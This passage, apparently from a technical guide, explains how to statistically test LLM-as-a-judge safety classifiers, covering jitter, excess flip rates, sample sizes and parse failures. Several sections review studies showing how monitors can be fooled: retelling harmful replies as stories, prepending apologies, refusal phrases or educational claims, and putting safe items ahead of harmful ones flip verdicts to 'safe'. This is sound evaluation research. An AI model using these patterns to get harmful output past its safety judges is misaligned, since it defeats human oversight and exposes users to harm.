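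Evidence on shared errors suggests that using different models isn't enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in a safety dataset. The average correlation between the errors of any two of them was 0.60. To express this as a number of independent judges, they use the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

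where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.60 give 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4. The majority verdict was right on 68% of the pairs, slightly less than the 71% average for the individual judges. SANE's panel is narrower still, since it consists of three answers from one model. Voting can remove that model's random slips, but not a misunderstanding that affects all three answers.

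Choosing a validator from another company may help only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they come from the same developer and if they are individually accurate. On a general benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was only 0.07, but the smaller models were much less accurate.

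### Limiting the error with a human-checked sample

People can find out how far to trust a validating model by checking a sample of the tests. For *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) had a model introduce errors into 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning. Three validating models judged that 97.8% of the changes had made the step wrong, as intended. Human annotators then labelled 219 of the steps and agreed with one of the validators, GPT-5.2, on 95.9% of them.

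The direction of the nine disagreements matters more than their number. In seven, GPT-5.2 rejected a change that the person accepted. In the other two, or 0.9% of the 219, it accepted a change that the person rejected, and with a sample of this size the true rate could be as high as about 3%. If the company had such a sample and its judge failed 15% of the tests, invalid tests that the validator wrongly accepted could account for at most about 3 of those 15 percentage points. If the judge failed only 4%, they could account for most of its failures.

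Cornish and colleagues also recalculated their main results without the changes that the validators had rejected, and no value moved by more than 0.01. The company could do the same with its doubtful cases. It couldn't assume 95.9% agreement for its own cases, though, because whether a mathematical step is wrong is usually clearer than whether a remark is demeaning.

A random sample is a slow way to find false alarms if the judge fails few tests. It is more efficient to have a person read the failures, as Cho and colleagues did. If there are too many to read, they suggest prioritizing those more likely to be real, based on the type of relation and how much the outputs differ.

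Reading the judge's failures can't reveal the bias that Tang and Qu found, because the tests that the validator rejects never reach the judge. The company would also need a person to read some of those rejected tests, and could then run the judge on the ones that the person considers sound. If the judge fails these more often than the accepted tests, the validator has been removing difficult tests and the judge's pass rate is too high.

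## Telling a real failure from random variation

A judge can fail a valid test by chance. Suppose the company adds a blank line to the draft to Khadija and the verdict changes from "harassing" to "safe". The blank line may have caused the change, but the verdict might also have changed if the judge had read the original draft again.

### Why a judge can disagree with itself

A language model judge often gives different verdicts on the same input, even with its temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer. At zero it always picks the most probable token, which should make the verdict the same every time.

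The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a provider's server processes many people's requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

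Thinking Machines prompted Qwen3-235B with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Responses can diverge like this at many points when a judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a reasoning model's output can change its chain of thought and affect its accuracy.

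Software that always adds numbers in the same order makes a model's answers repeatable. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers with it, but it was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model. *LLM-42* (2026) presents another method. But a company that uses its judge through a provider's API usually can't change the provider's software.

Setting the temperature to zero is still worthwhile. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it cut the rate at which repeated verdicts differed from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on standard benchmarks of answer quality. Repeated verdicts differed between 0.13% and 9.7% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Most of the disagreement came from close calls. In a pilot with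 50 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 items. On the other ten, pairs of runs disagreed about a third of the time.

A rerun can also make a judge look more stable than it is. If the provider returns a saved answer when it receives the same input again, the second verdict isn't a new judgment. Ayyagari did not prevent this caching and therefore treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

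### Jitter and the excess flip rate

Jitter is the rate at which a judge's verdicts differ when it reads the same input again. To measure it, Weng and colleagues run the judge on each item three times at temperature zero and compare the three pairs of verdicts. If an item gets "harassing", "harassing" and "safe", two of the three pairs differ, so the jitter for that item is 67%. The judge's jitter is the average over all items.

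The excess flip rate is the flip rate under a change minus the jitter:

excess flip rate = flip rate under the change − jitter

This subtraction can change how a result should be interpreted. When Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, GPT-5.4-mini changed roughly 7–9% of its verdicts under each type of rewording, but its jitter was 6.8%. Across all the equivalent rewordings, the excess over jitter was only 1.1 percentage points, which chance could explain. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed fewer verdicts, about 4%, but its jitter was only 0.7%, so the rewording caused most of the changes.

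Random variation can also make a judge pass a test it should fail. Suppose a judge with 7% jitter ignores the removal of an insult. About half of its random flips will go from "harassing" to "safe", so it will still pass about 3.5% of the tests that require this reversal.

The excess flip rate has a blind spot. Let p be the probability that the judge labels the original draft "harassing", and q the probability that it labels the changed draft "harassing". Two runs on the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and a run on the original differs from a run on the changed draft with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the first from the second gives

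excess = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

If the change has no effect, q equals p and the excess is zero. But the excess is also zero whenever p is 0.5. A paraphrase could raise the probability of "harassing" from 50% to 90% without adding any flips, because repeated verdicts on the original already differed half the time. The excess can also be negative. If p is 0.9 and the change raises it to 1, the excess is −8 points because the judge has become more consistent. The company should also compare how many drafts the judge labels "harassing" before and after the change.

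The comparison should use a single run on each side. The majority verdict from several unchanged runs is more stable than a single run, so a new run differs from it less often. If p is 0.9 and the change does nothing, a new run differs from a single earlier run 18% of the time, but from the majority of three earlier runs only about 12% of the time. Subtracting 18% from a comparison against the majority would therefore hide some real effects.

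The company should also score the changed and unchanged drafts in mixed order over the same period. If it measured jitter in March and tested the changed drafts in April, the effect of a judge model update in between could be mistaken for an effect of the change to the drafts.

### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose the company has an original verdict for each of 200 drafts. It runs the judge once more on each unchanged draft and once on a version with a different layout. The new layout flips 26 verdicts and the rerun flips 14:

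| | Flips on the rerun | Does not flip on the rerun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips under the new layout | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Does not flip under the new layout | 8 | 166 | 174 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The flip rate is 26/200, or 13%, and the jitter is 14/200, or 7%. The excess is 6 percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could explain this difference. It uses only the 28 drafts that flipped in one comparison but not the other. If the layout had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to flip under the new layout or on the rerun, like the toss of a fair coin. The expected split would be 14 to 14, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √28. The actual split was 20 to 8:

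z = (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) = 12 / 5.29 ≈ 2.27

If the layout had no effect, a result at least this far from zero in either direction would occur about 2.3% of the time (the p-value). An exact calculation based on coin tosses gives 3.6%, which is more reliable for counts this small. Both are below the usual limit of 5%, so the evidence suggests that layout affects this judge.

A confidence interval shows how large the effect could be. The standard error of the excess is

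√(20 + 8 − (20 − 8)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.026

The 95% interval is 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.026, or roughly 1 to 11 percentage points. Weng and colleagues decided in advance that an excess above 5 points matters in practice, so the company has found an effect but can't tell whether it is large enough to matter.

The test also doesn't identify which of the 26 flips the layout caused. If unchanged drafts flip 7% of the time, about 14 flips would have happened anyway.

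### How many items a test needs

Smaller effects require many more items. Let δ be the excess that the company wants to detect, and d the share of drafts that flip in only one of the two comparisons. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the approximate number of drafts is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

In the example, 4% of drafts flipped only on the rerun. If that share stays the same, the requirements are:

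| Excess to detect | Share that flips in only one comparison | Drafts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 14% | about 300 |
| 3 points | 11% | about 960 |
| 1 point | 9% | about 7,100 |

With 200 drafts, the company had only about a 62% chance of detecting a true excess of 6 points. At three runs per draft, a test for a 3-point excess would take nearly 2,900 judge calls.

Weng and colleagues use a simpler formula that treats the jitter as known. With 7% jitter, the formula puts the number of drafts needed to detect a 3-point excess at about 630 instead of 960. That is too few when the company has to estimate the jitter from one rerun of the same drafts. More reruns make the estimate more precise, although they may not change it much. When Weng and colleagues used six reruns instead of three, their jitter estimates moved by at most 0.4 points and their pooled excess rates by at most 0.8 points.

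Many published tests are much smaller. Most of the tests that Dev and colleagues ran with their Judge Reliability Harness used ten items. If a judge passes 8 out of 10, the 95% interval for its true pass rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Even a judge that passes all ten could have a true pass rate as low as 72%, so ten items can't show that it is better than one that passes eight. A test this small is useful as a first check for judges that fail nearly every time, but not for comparing good judges.

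Zero failures also leave some uncertainty. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges two identical answers and asked which was better, so the correct verdict was a tie. Two judges, each tested with two sets of instructions, chose a winner in none of 102 cases. The upper limit for the true error rate is still 2.9%, because a judge with that rate would make no errors in 102 cases about 5% of the time. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, so the company would need about 300 tests without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1%. In a rerun on two other judges, one chose a winner twice with one set of instructions, which put its upper limit at about 6%, above the 5% that Usami and colleagues had set as acceptable.

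### Setting a tolerance for scores

Requiring identical scores makes a judge look worse than it is. Dev and colleagues had judges score student essays from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 40% of the paraphrased essays, but its average error on the benchmark was 0.34 points, so most of its mistakes must have been small. Across the four judges, average error ranged from 0.23 to 0.48 points.

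The tolerance should come from reruns on unchanged items. Suppose the harassment score for the same draft varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042. If the variation follows a normal distribution, two scores for an unchanged draft would differ by more than 0.05, the tolerance in the catalogue of relations, about 24% of the time. A tolerance of 0.083 would reduce this to 5%. The company could also average four runs per draft, which would halve the random variation and allow a tolerance of about 0.04 with the same 5% rate.

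A wide tolerance can hide a small but consistent effect. If a new layout lowered every score by 0.04, most drafts would still pass with a tolerance of 0.083. But the average difference over 200 drafts would have a standard error of only 0.003, so the shift would be obvious. This is why it helps to test the average difference as well as count the drafts that exceed the tolerance. Random variation tends to be larger for borderline drafts, so a tolerance based only on clear cases may be too narrow for them.

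### Related items and multiple tests

The calculations above assume that the drafts are independent. They aren't if the company makes five paraphrases of each of 40 drafts and counts them as 200 separate tests. A draft close to the threshold may flip under all five paraphrases, while a clear threat flips under none. If the correlation between results from the same draft is 0.5, the 200 tests carry about as much information as 67 independent ones (200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

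The cluster bootstrap accounts for this. The company randomly draws 40 drafts from its 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all five paraphrases and the reruns with each. It calculates the excess flip rate for this sample and repeats the process many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these rates. Weng and colleagues use 10,000 samples, correct for skewed results, and keep results from the same item together.

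The unit to resample can be larger than a single item. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a judge mark 210 answers to 15 science questions and resampled whole questions instead of answers, because answers to the same question shared a checklist. Similarly, the company should keep drafts written from the same template together when it resamples.

Testing more relations raises the chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's correction keeps that chance at 5% or less. The company sorts the p-values of its m tests from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose the layout test was one of five and had the smallest p-value, 0.023. Its limit would be 0.05/5, or 0.01, so the company could no longer claim an effect.

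Usami and colleagues applied this correction to the four results that showed no errors. If a judge wrongly chose a winner 5% of the time, the probability of it making no errors in 102 cases would be 0.95¹⁰², or about 0.53%. Multiplying by four gives 2.1%, which is still below 5%.

The correction makes real faults harder to detect, so a company that tests dozens of relations needs larger samples. It can limit the increase by choosing a few important relations before it sees any results and treating the others as exploratory. It can then retest interesting exploratory results on new drafts.

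### Running one item many times

In 2007, Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing, a way to test programs with random outputs. It combines metamorphic relations with hypothesis tests. The tester runs the program many times on both the source input and the follow-up input, then checks whether the two sets of outputs satisfy the relation, rather than comparing a single pair of outputs. The review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) lists uses of the method in health care simulation and optimization software. *Systematic Testing of Genetic Algorithms* (2018) applies the same idea to programs that search for solutions by random variation and selection.

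This method can detect effects that the excess flip rate misses. Suppose the judge labels a borderline draft "harassing" in 10 of 20 runs, and a paraphrase of it in 18 of 20. If those proportions are the true probabilities, the expected excess flip rate is zero. But if the paraphrase had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 1.4% of the time.

The 40 runs give strong evidence about one draft but none about the others. With 600 calls, the company could give 15 drafts 40 runs each or all 200 drafts three runs each. Covering all 200 drafts is better for estimating how often a change affects verdicts, while 40 runs per draft is better for finding out whether a particular flip was real.

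A statistical test can be wrong in either direction, and *Testing Scientific Software* notes that such a test can't decide whether a single test case has passed or failed. Tests in software development normally have to pass or fail, so the company could set a minimum pass rate instead. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) does this by generating follow-up cases until there is enough evidence that the pass rate is above a chosen bound. One method it suggests is the sequential probability ratio test, which updates the evidence after each case. This can save many calls when a judge is clearly good or bad. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every case and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false alarms.

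### Unreadable and misread outputs

A flip rate compares two verdicts, so it is undefined if the parser can't read one of them. How these cases are handled can matter more than any of the statistics above. For Gemini-3-Flash, Weng and colleagues dropped 55 of 300 items because the verdicts under the original policy were unreadable. The other 245 items, each with three equivalent rewordings of the policy, gave 735 comparisons. In 153 of these, the output under the reworded policy was unreadable.

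Among the 582 readable pairs, the excess flip rate was 7.6%. Adding the 1.1% jitter gives about 51 flips. If all 153 unreadable pairs were also flips, the total would be about 204 of 735, or nearly 28%, and the excess would be 26.6%. If none of them were, the excess would be about 5.8%. This range excludes the 55 dropped items. When Weng and colleagues later repeated the experiment, the two published figures, 7.6% and 26.6%, fell to 3.2% and 17.7%, possibly because the provider had updated the model.

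Dropping unreadable outputs is safe only if they occur at random, and they often don't. Zhu could not read 30 of the judge's 210 outputs, and all 30 came from three of the 15 questions, two of which lost all their answers. If the company's judge produced unreadable outputs mainly for threats, dropping them would leave mostly mild insults in the test.

Developers can prevent many of these failures. Ayyagari found that about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs were unreadable when it judged in free text, mostly because long, repetitive answers reached the length limit before the verdict. The rate fell to almost zero when the provider's software forced the output into a fixed structure. But Weng and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash accepted the structured-output setting and still returned ordinary prose, so they didn't use such settings for any judge.

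When some outputs remain unreadable, the company should count them separately for the original and changed inputs, allow the same number of retries for both, and report the excess with and without them. If a harmless change makes more outputs unreadable, that is a fault in the judge configuration even if every readable verdict stays the same. Usami and colleagues are stricter: they count unreadable outputs as errors and don't evaluate a judge if more than 1% of its outputs are invalid. In one of their experiments, the 1% limit excluded gpt-oss-20b even though it had chosen the right answer 98% of the time.

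A parser can also misread a valid verdict and record a flip that never happened. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Flaw or Artifact?* how much crude scoring can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to wording. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompts. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, one method scored the models by the probability they assigned to each option. Gemma-2's accuracy under this method had a standard deviation of 0.28 across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. When an LLM judge instead compared the model's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was only 0.005. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

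The problem was the quality of the scoring rules, because the rankings were about equally stable under both methods on mathematics questions, where the software could recognize equivalent formulas. The company could have a similar problem if its parser accepts only the one-word answer "harassing". If a reworded policy leads the judge to write "This reply is harassing" and the parser treats that as "safe", the test records a flip although the verdict is the same. Reading the judge's original text for some of the flips would reveal this.

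However, the low variation that Hua and colleagues measured doesn't show that safety judges are stable. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to check whether another answer matched it, which is much easier than applying a harassment policy to a borderline draft.

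## What happens when the judged response is changed

Researchers have tested safety judges by rewriting replies in another style, adding polite sentences, changing the layout and joining several replies. They found two kinds of error: invariance failures, in which a verdict changes when it should stay the same, and missed harms, in which the judge labels a harmful item safe. An error can be both, as when a judge correctly flags the draft to Khadija but labels it safe once someone adds a blank line. If the judge flags a polite, harmless draft only after the layout changes, the error is just an invariance failure.

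### Retelling a reply as a story

Eiras and colleagues compared their four judges' verdicts on the 100 original replies with those on the bullet-point, news and story versions. The replies came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and three people had labelled each one. All four judges were open models trained for safety judging. Storytelling had the largest effect:

| Judge | Harmful replies missed: original | Harmful replies missed: story | Safe replies flagged: original | Safe replies flagged: story |
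|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own judge | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The false negative rate rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's judge, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives an increase of 12 points for WildGuard, but 12% is the new rate.) The human labels for the stories matched those for the original responses, so the extra misses are also invariance failures.

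These three judges also flagged fewer of the safe replies, so the narrative style made them more likely to answer "safe" whatever the reply contained. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter instead. Much of this change doesn't show up in accuracy. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, because it missed five more unsafe replies but wrongly flagged three fewer safe ones.

The other styles did less damage. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. The news style doubled the number of harmful replies that HarmBench's judge missed, from 6 to 12, but changed the other judges' counts by one at most.

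With only 50 harmful replies, some of these differences could be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts changed in each direction, but the totals put limits on the p-values. For storytelling, the p-value is at most about 2.3% for HarmBench's judge and at least about 6% for WildGuard, so WildGuard's increase is only suggestive. Neither figure includes a correction for testing 12 combinations of judge and style. Eiras and colleagues also tested deliberate attempts to mislead the judges, some of which caused far more errors than any restyling.

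Replies from different chatbots differ in style even when no one edits them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including HarmBench's judge and Llama Guard 3, on replies from four chatbots to several kinds of hostile request. On average, the judges' accuracy was only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. The replies also differed in content, so the study can't show how many of the errors came from style.

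### An apology before the harmful text

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3, Command R and Mistral families. Each judge read two replies to the same request and said which was safer, or that they tied. The study's best-known result, that an apology can shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%, therefore describes a change in how judges compare two replies, not in how they score one reply for harassment.

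The 98% comes from a test in which the judge compared a reply with a copy of itself that began with an apology for not answering. The rest of the text was the same, so the right answer was always a tie. The measure is a net win rate:

net win rate = share of comparisons won by the copy with the apology − share won by the original

A judge that always answered "tie" would get 0%, and one that always chose the apologetic copy would get 100%. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest rate, which the paper gives as 98% in one place and 97% in another. The rate was 83% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R had −49%, so it chose the copy without the apology more often than the apologetic one.

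The net win rate measures how consistently the judge prefers the reply with an apology, not how much safer it rates that reply. When two texts are otherwise identical, even a very slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison, so these figures don't mean that an apology made 98% of harmful replies pass as safe.

In a second test, closer to ordinary use, the judges compared replies from two different chatbots, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all the replies from one of them. This changed that chatbot's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 13 with GPT-4o and 1 with Command R Plus. Random variation can't explain the largest shifts. When the judges repeated the same comparisons at temperature zero, between 0% and 5.7% of their votes changed, but the win rates moved by no more than 0.6 points.

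Judges that agreed more with human labels were not necessarily better at ignoring apologies. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, at 71%, but a net win rate of 66% for apologies. Command R Plus had one of the two lowest agreement scores, 62%, but a net win rate of −2%. Differences in instructions probably lowered all the agreement scores. The judges were instructed to answer "tie" if two replies were equally safe, while the human annotators were encouraged to choose the better-written one.

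A majority vote of three judges, chosen partly because some of their biases were opposite, reduced the effects but did not remove them.

#### The same test with single verdicts

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of the test with judges that label one reply at a time. They added fixed sentences before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench. They left the replies themselves unchanged, so no rewriting model could have altered their meaning.

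The table gives the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that became "safe" for three of these additions. Zhou and colleagues report jitter as the share of replies that did not get the same verdict in all three runs. The jitter figures in the table are two thirds of theirs, to match the pairwise measure used earlier.

| Judge | Refusal phrase | Claim of educational purpose | Disclaimer | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
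| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 clearly had a problem, but with different sentences. A test that used only the refusal phrase would have understated the fault in Llama Guard 4, and one that used only the claim of educational purpose would have missed the fault in GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek's flips were about as common as its jitter. (The jitter for Llama Guard 4 comes from replies with added sentences, because its provider did not allow reruns on the originals.)

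Most of GPT-4o-mini's flips were stable. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts on each changed reply, the flip rate was still 18.2%. The rate also depended heavily on the subject. The refusal phrase flipped 46% of the correct verdicts on disinformation but none of the 17 on malware and hacking. A developer whose test replies were mostly about malware might have missed the problem.

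The result for GPT-4o-mini fits the earlier study, in which an apology moved win rates by 12 points when this model was the judge. But the two tests don't isolate the same effect, because Zhou and colleagues' refusal phrase also presented the reply as hypothetical, and they did not test the two parts separately. A different grading prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate to 1.7%, so the weakness depends on the grading prompt as well as the model.

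Some invariance failures made a judge more accurate. Adding a disclaimer led Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag ten harmful replies that it had missed, and no verdict changed the other way. The table shows 0.0% for this judge because that column counts only changes from "unsafe" to "safe", even though the disclaimer changed its verdicts. This inconsistency would make a chatbot that uses disclaimers appear less safe than one that gives the same harmful answers without them.

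Human reviewers checked 100 flips from the whole experiment and confirmed that 90 were judge errors. In the other ten, the benchmark had wrongly labelled a harmful reply as a refusal. The replies came from older chatbots, and about 60% of the replies stopped mid-sentence. Two of the LLM judges were built for moderation and the rest were small or mid-sized general models, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

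### Length, layout and paraphrase

In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's more realistic test, making one chatbot's replies wordier while keeping their meaning changed its win rate by at most 2 points. When judges compared a reply with a longer copy of itself, most of those that didn't answer "tie" chose the shorter version as safer more often than the longer one. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest such preference, with a net win rate of −25% for the longer copy. This contradicts the common belief that judges favour long answers, although that belief comes mostly from tests of general quality.

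Dev and colleagues tested length, layout and paraphrase with the Judge Reliability Harness. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They judged replies from HarmBench and from FORTRESS, a benchmark about threats to national security and public safety, and scored student essays from the PERSUADE collection. The table shows the judges' average scores:

| Change | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
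|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 68.2% | 83.3% | 37.5% |
| Layout (three tests) | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 76.7% | 65.0% | 42.5% |

The percentages show how often the judge's answer matched the expected label, not how often its verdict stayed the same. A judge that wrongly labels a harmful reply safe, both before and after blank lines are added, fails the layout test even though it correctly ignored the layout. The row for exact copies shows how large this problem can be, since the judges scored only 68.2% on HarmBench with the text unchanged.

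Changing a response's layout was more disruptive than paraphrasing it on HarmBench and PERSUADE. Dev and colleagues worry that chatbots' different formatting habits could therefore affect comparisons between them. On HarmBench, layout changes lowered the average by 7 to 18 points compared with exact copies, while paraphrasing raised it slightly. But on PERSUADE, two of the three layout tests had higher averages than the exact copies, which weakens the case for concern. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing was much more disruptive than layout changes.

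The samples of ten items (or 15, which fits the HarmBench percentages better) are also too small to settle the question. The difference between paraphrase and the worst layout test on HarmBench is about three items per judge. All four judges evaluated the same items, so a few unusual replies could have lowered every judge's score.

The bullet-point result from Eiras and colleagues doesn't contradict a layout effect. They tested specialized safety models and had a language model reword the replies as lists, whereas Dev and colleagues used general models as judges and changed only spacing and indentation. The company would have to test its own judge on the kinds of layout its chatbot produces.

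A newer paper, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), tested paraphrase on a different task, in which judges had to find the step where an AI agent had made a mistake. DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrased the agent's reasoning at that step in 285 records. GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Finding an agent's mistake differs from judging harm, and accuracy can stay steady even when individual verdicts change in opposite directions.

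### Several replies in one input

In 2024, Fandina and colleagues tested what happens when a judge reads several requests and replies together. They asked an older chatbot 1,000 questions designed to elicit harmful answers, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o score each reply from 1 (safest) to 5. For each judge, they took 50 question-and-reply pairs that it had scored 4 or 5 and randomly joined them into 1,000 groups of four. GPT-3.5 gave 203 of these groups a score of 1 or 2, which counts as safe. GPT-4o did this for only 2 groups.

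GPT-3.5 had classified all four items in each group as harmful when it scored them separately, so each of the 203 errors is an invariance failure. If those original scores were right, each error is also a missed harm. The 1,000 groups are not independent tests because each of the 50 items appears in about 80 of them, so a few unusual items could account for many of the errors.

GPT-4o did much worse when the groups mixed safe and harmful items. Fandina and colleagues made 1,000 groups of 16 and changed only the order:

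| Order of the 16 items | Groups GPT-4o scored as safe |
|---|---|
| Safest first | 80% |
| Random | about 40% |
| Most harmful first | 1% |

The change from 1% to 80% is an invariance failure, because the groups contained the same items each time. Many of the "safe" scores were probably missed harms too. GPT-4o had scored 50 of the 125 items in the pool as harmful, so fewer than 1 in 3,000 random groups of 16 would contain none of them. If a conversation counts as harmful when any part of it is, almost every group should have been scored harmful, and GPT-4o missed the harm in about 40% of the groups even when the order was random.

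GPT-4o had passed the joining test almost perfectly because those groups contained only harmful items, so no safe item could come first. A developer who tested only that kind of group would not have discovered the order effect. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to order, especially in longer groups. Reversing the order switched its verdict between safe and harmful for 24.4% of groups of eight and 45.9% of groups of 16. Repeating the same request and reply many times had almost no effect on either judge, so length alone doesn't explain the errors.

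The inputs were unlike real conversations. Fandina and colleagues put all the requests in one block and all the replies in another, so the judge had to match each reply to its request. The judge prompt was written for a single request and reply, and had no instructions for scoring a group in which only some items were harmful. Some of the order effect may come from these missing instructions.

Later studies confirm that position can still affect judges, although none repeats this test. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges on spoken dialogues of three to ten turns and found that their performance depended strongly on which turn was unsafe. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges compared two replies, swapping the order of the replies moved a chatbot's win rate by up to 29 points. That error can put the wrong chatbot ahead, but it doesn't mean that the judge missed a harmful reply, because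 the judge only had to say which reply was safer.

Newer judges seem steadier in simpler tests. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on safety, toxicity and other judging tasks. The researchers repeated the same input, added a random string to the prompt, and presented two opposing arguments in both orders. On average across the three tests, the judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts, even though the researchers chose items likely to leave judges uncertain. But two arguments are much easier to track than 16 exchanges, so a judge that rarely changed its verdicts in these tests could still miss harm late in a long conversation.

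### Harms that invariance tests do not find

A judge can look stable while missing many harmful replies. ShieldGemma missed 25 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form, 24 as bullet points and 26 as news.

The toxicity judge in which the Judge Reliability Harness found no faults is a milder case. When Ludwick and Hsiao tested it on a separate set of human-labeled comments, it had only about an 80% chance of scoring a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

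Changing a response so that the correct verdict reverses can reveal such misses. When Dev and colleagues did this, the four judges gave the new correct verdict 63.3% of the time on HarmBench and 50% of the time on FORTRESS. The judges had scored 83.3% on exact copies in FORTRESS. These averages combine harmful responses that the judges passed with safe ones that they flagged, so they don't show which error was more common.

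The tests on the edited AgentHarm records do separate the two errors. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did better overall than Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two judges compared earlier:

| Judge | Correct on violating records | Correct on satisfactory records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
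| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 (68.75%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) |

The errors in the middle column are missed harms, and those in the last column are false alarms. None of them is necessarily an invariance failure, because the edits were supposed to determine the verdict. Claude Opus 4.5 missed only three more violations than each of the other judges. The 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 44% to 86%, and the interval for each of the others runs from about 64% to 97%, so the test can't establish that Opus is the worst of the four at detecting violations. The developer can still read the five records in which Opus missed a violation that a person had reviewed.

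## What happens when the judge's instructions are changed

A judge's verdict depends on its policy and prompt as well as on the reply. If the company's lawyers only rewrite the harassment policy in more formal language, the verdicts on the 500 replies should stay the same. If they narrow the definition of harassment, verdicts should change only from "harassing" to "safe".

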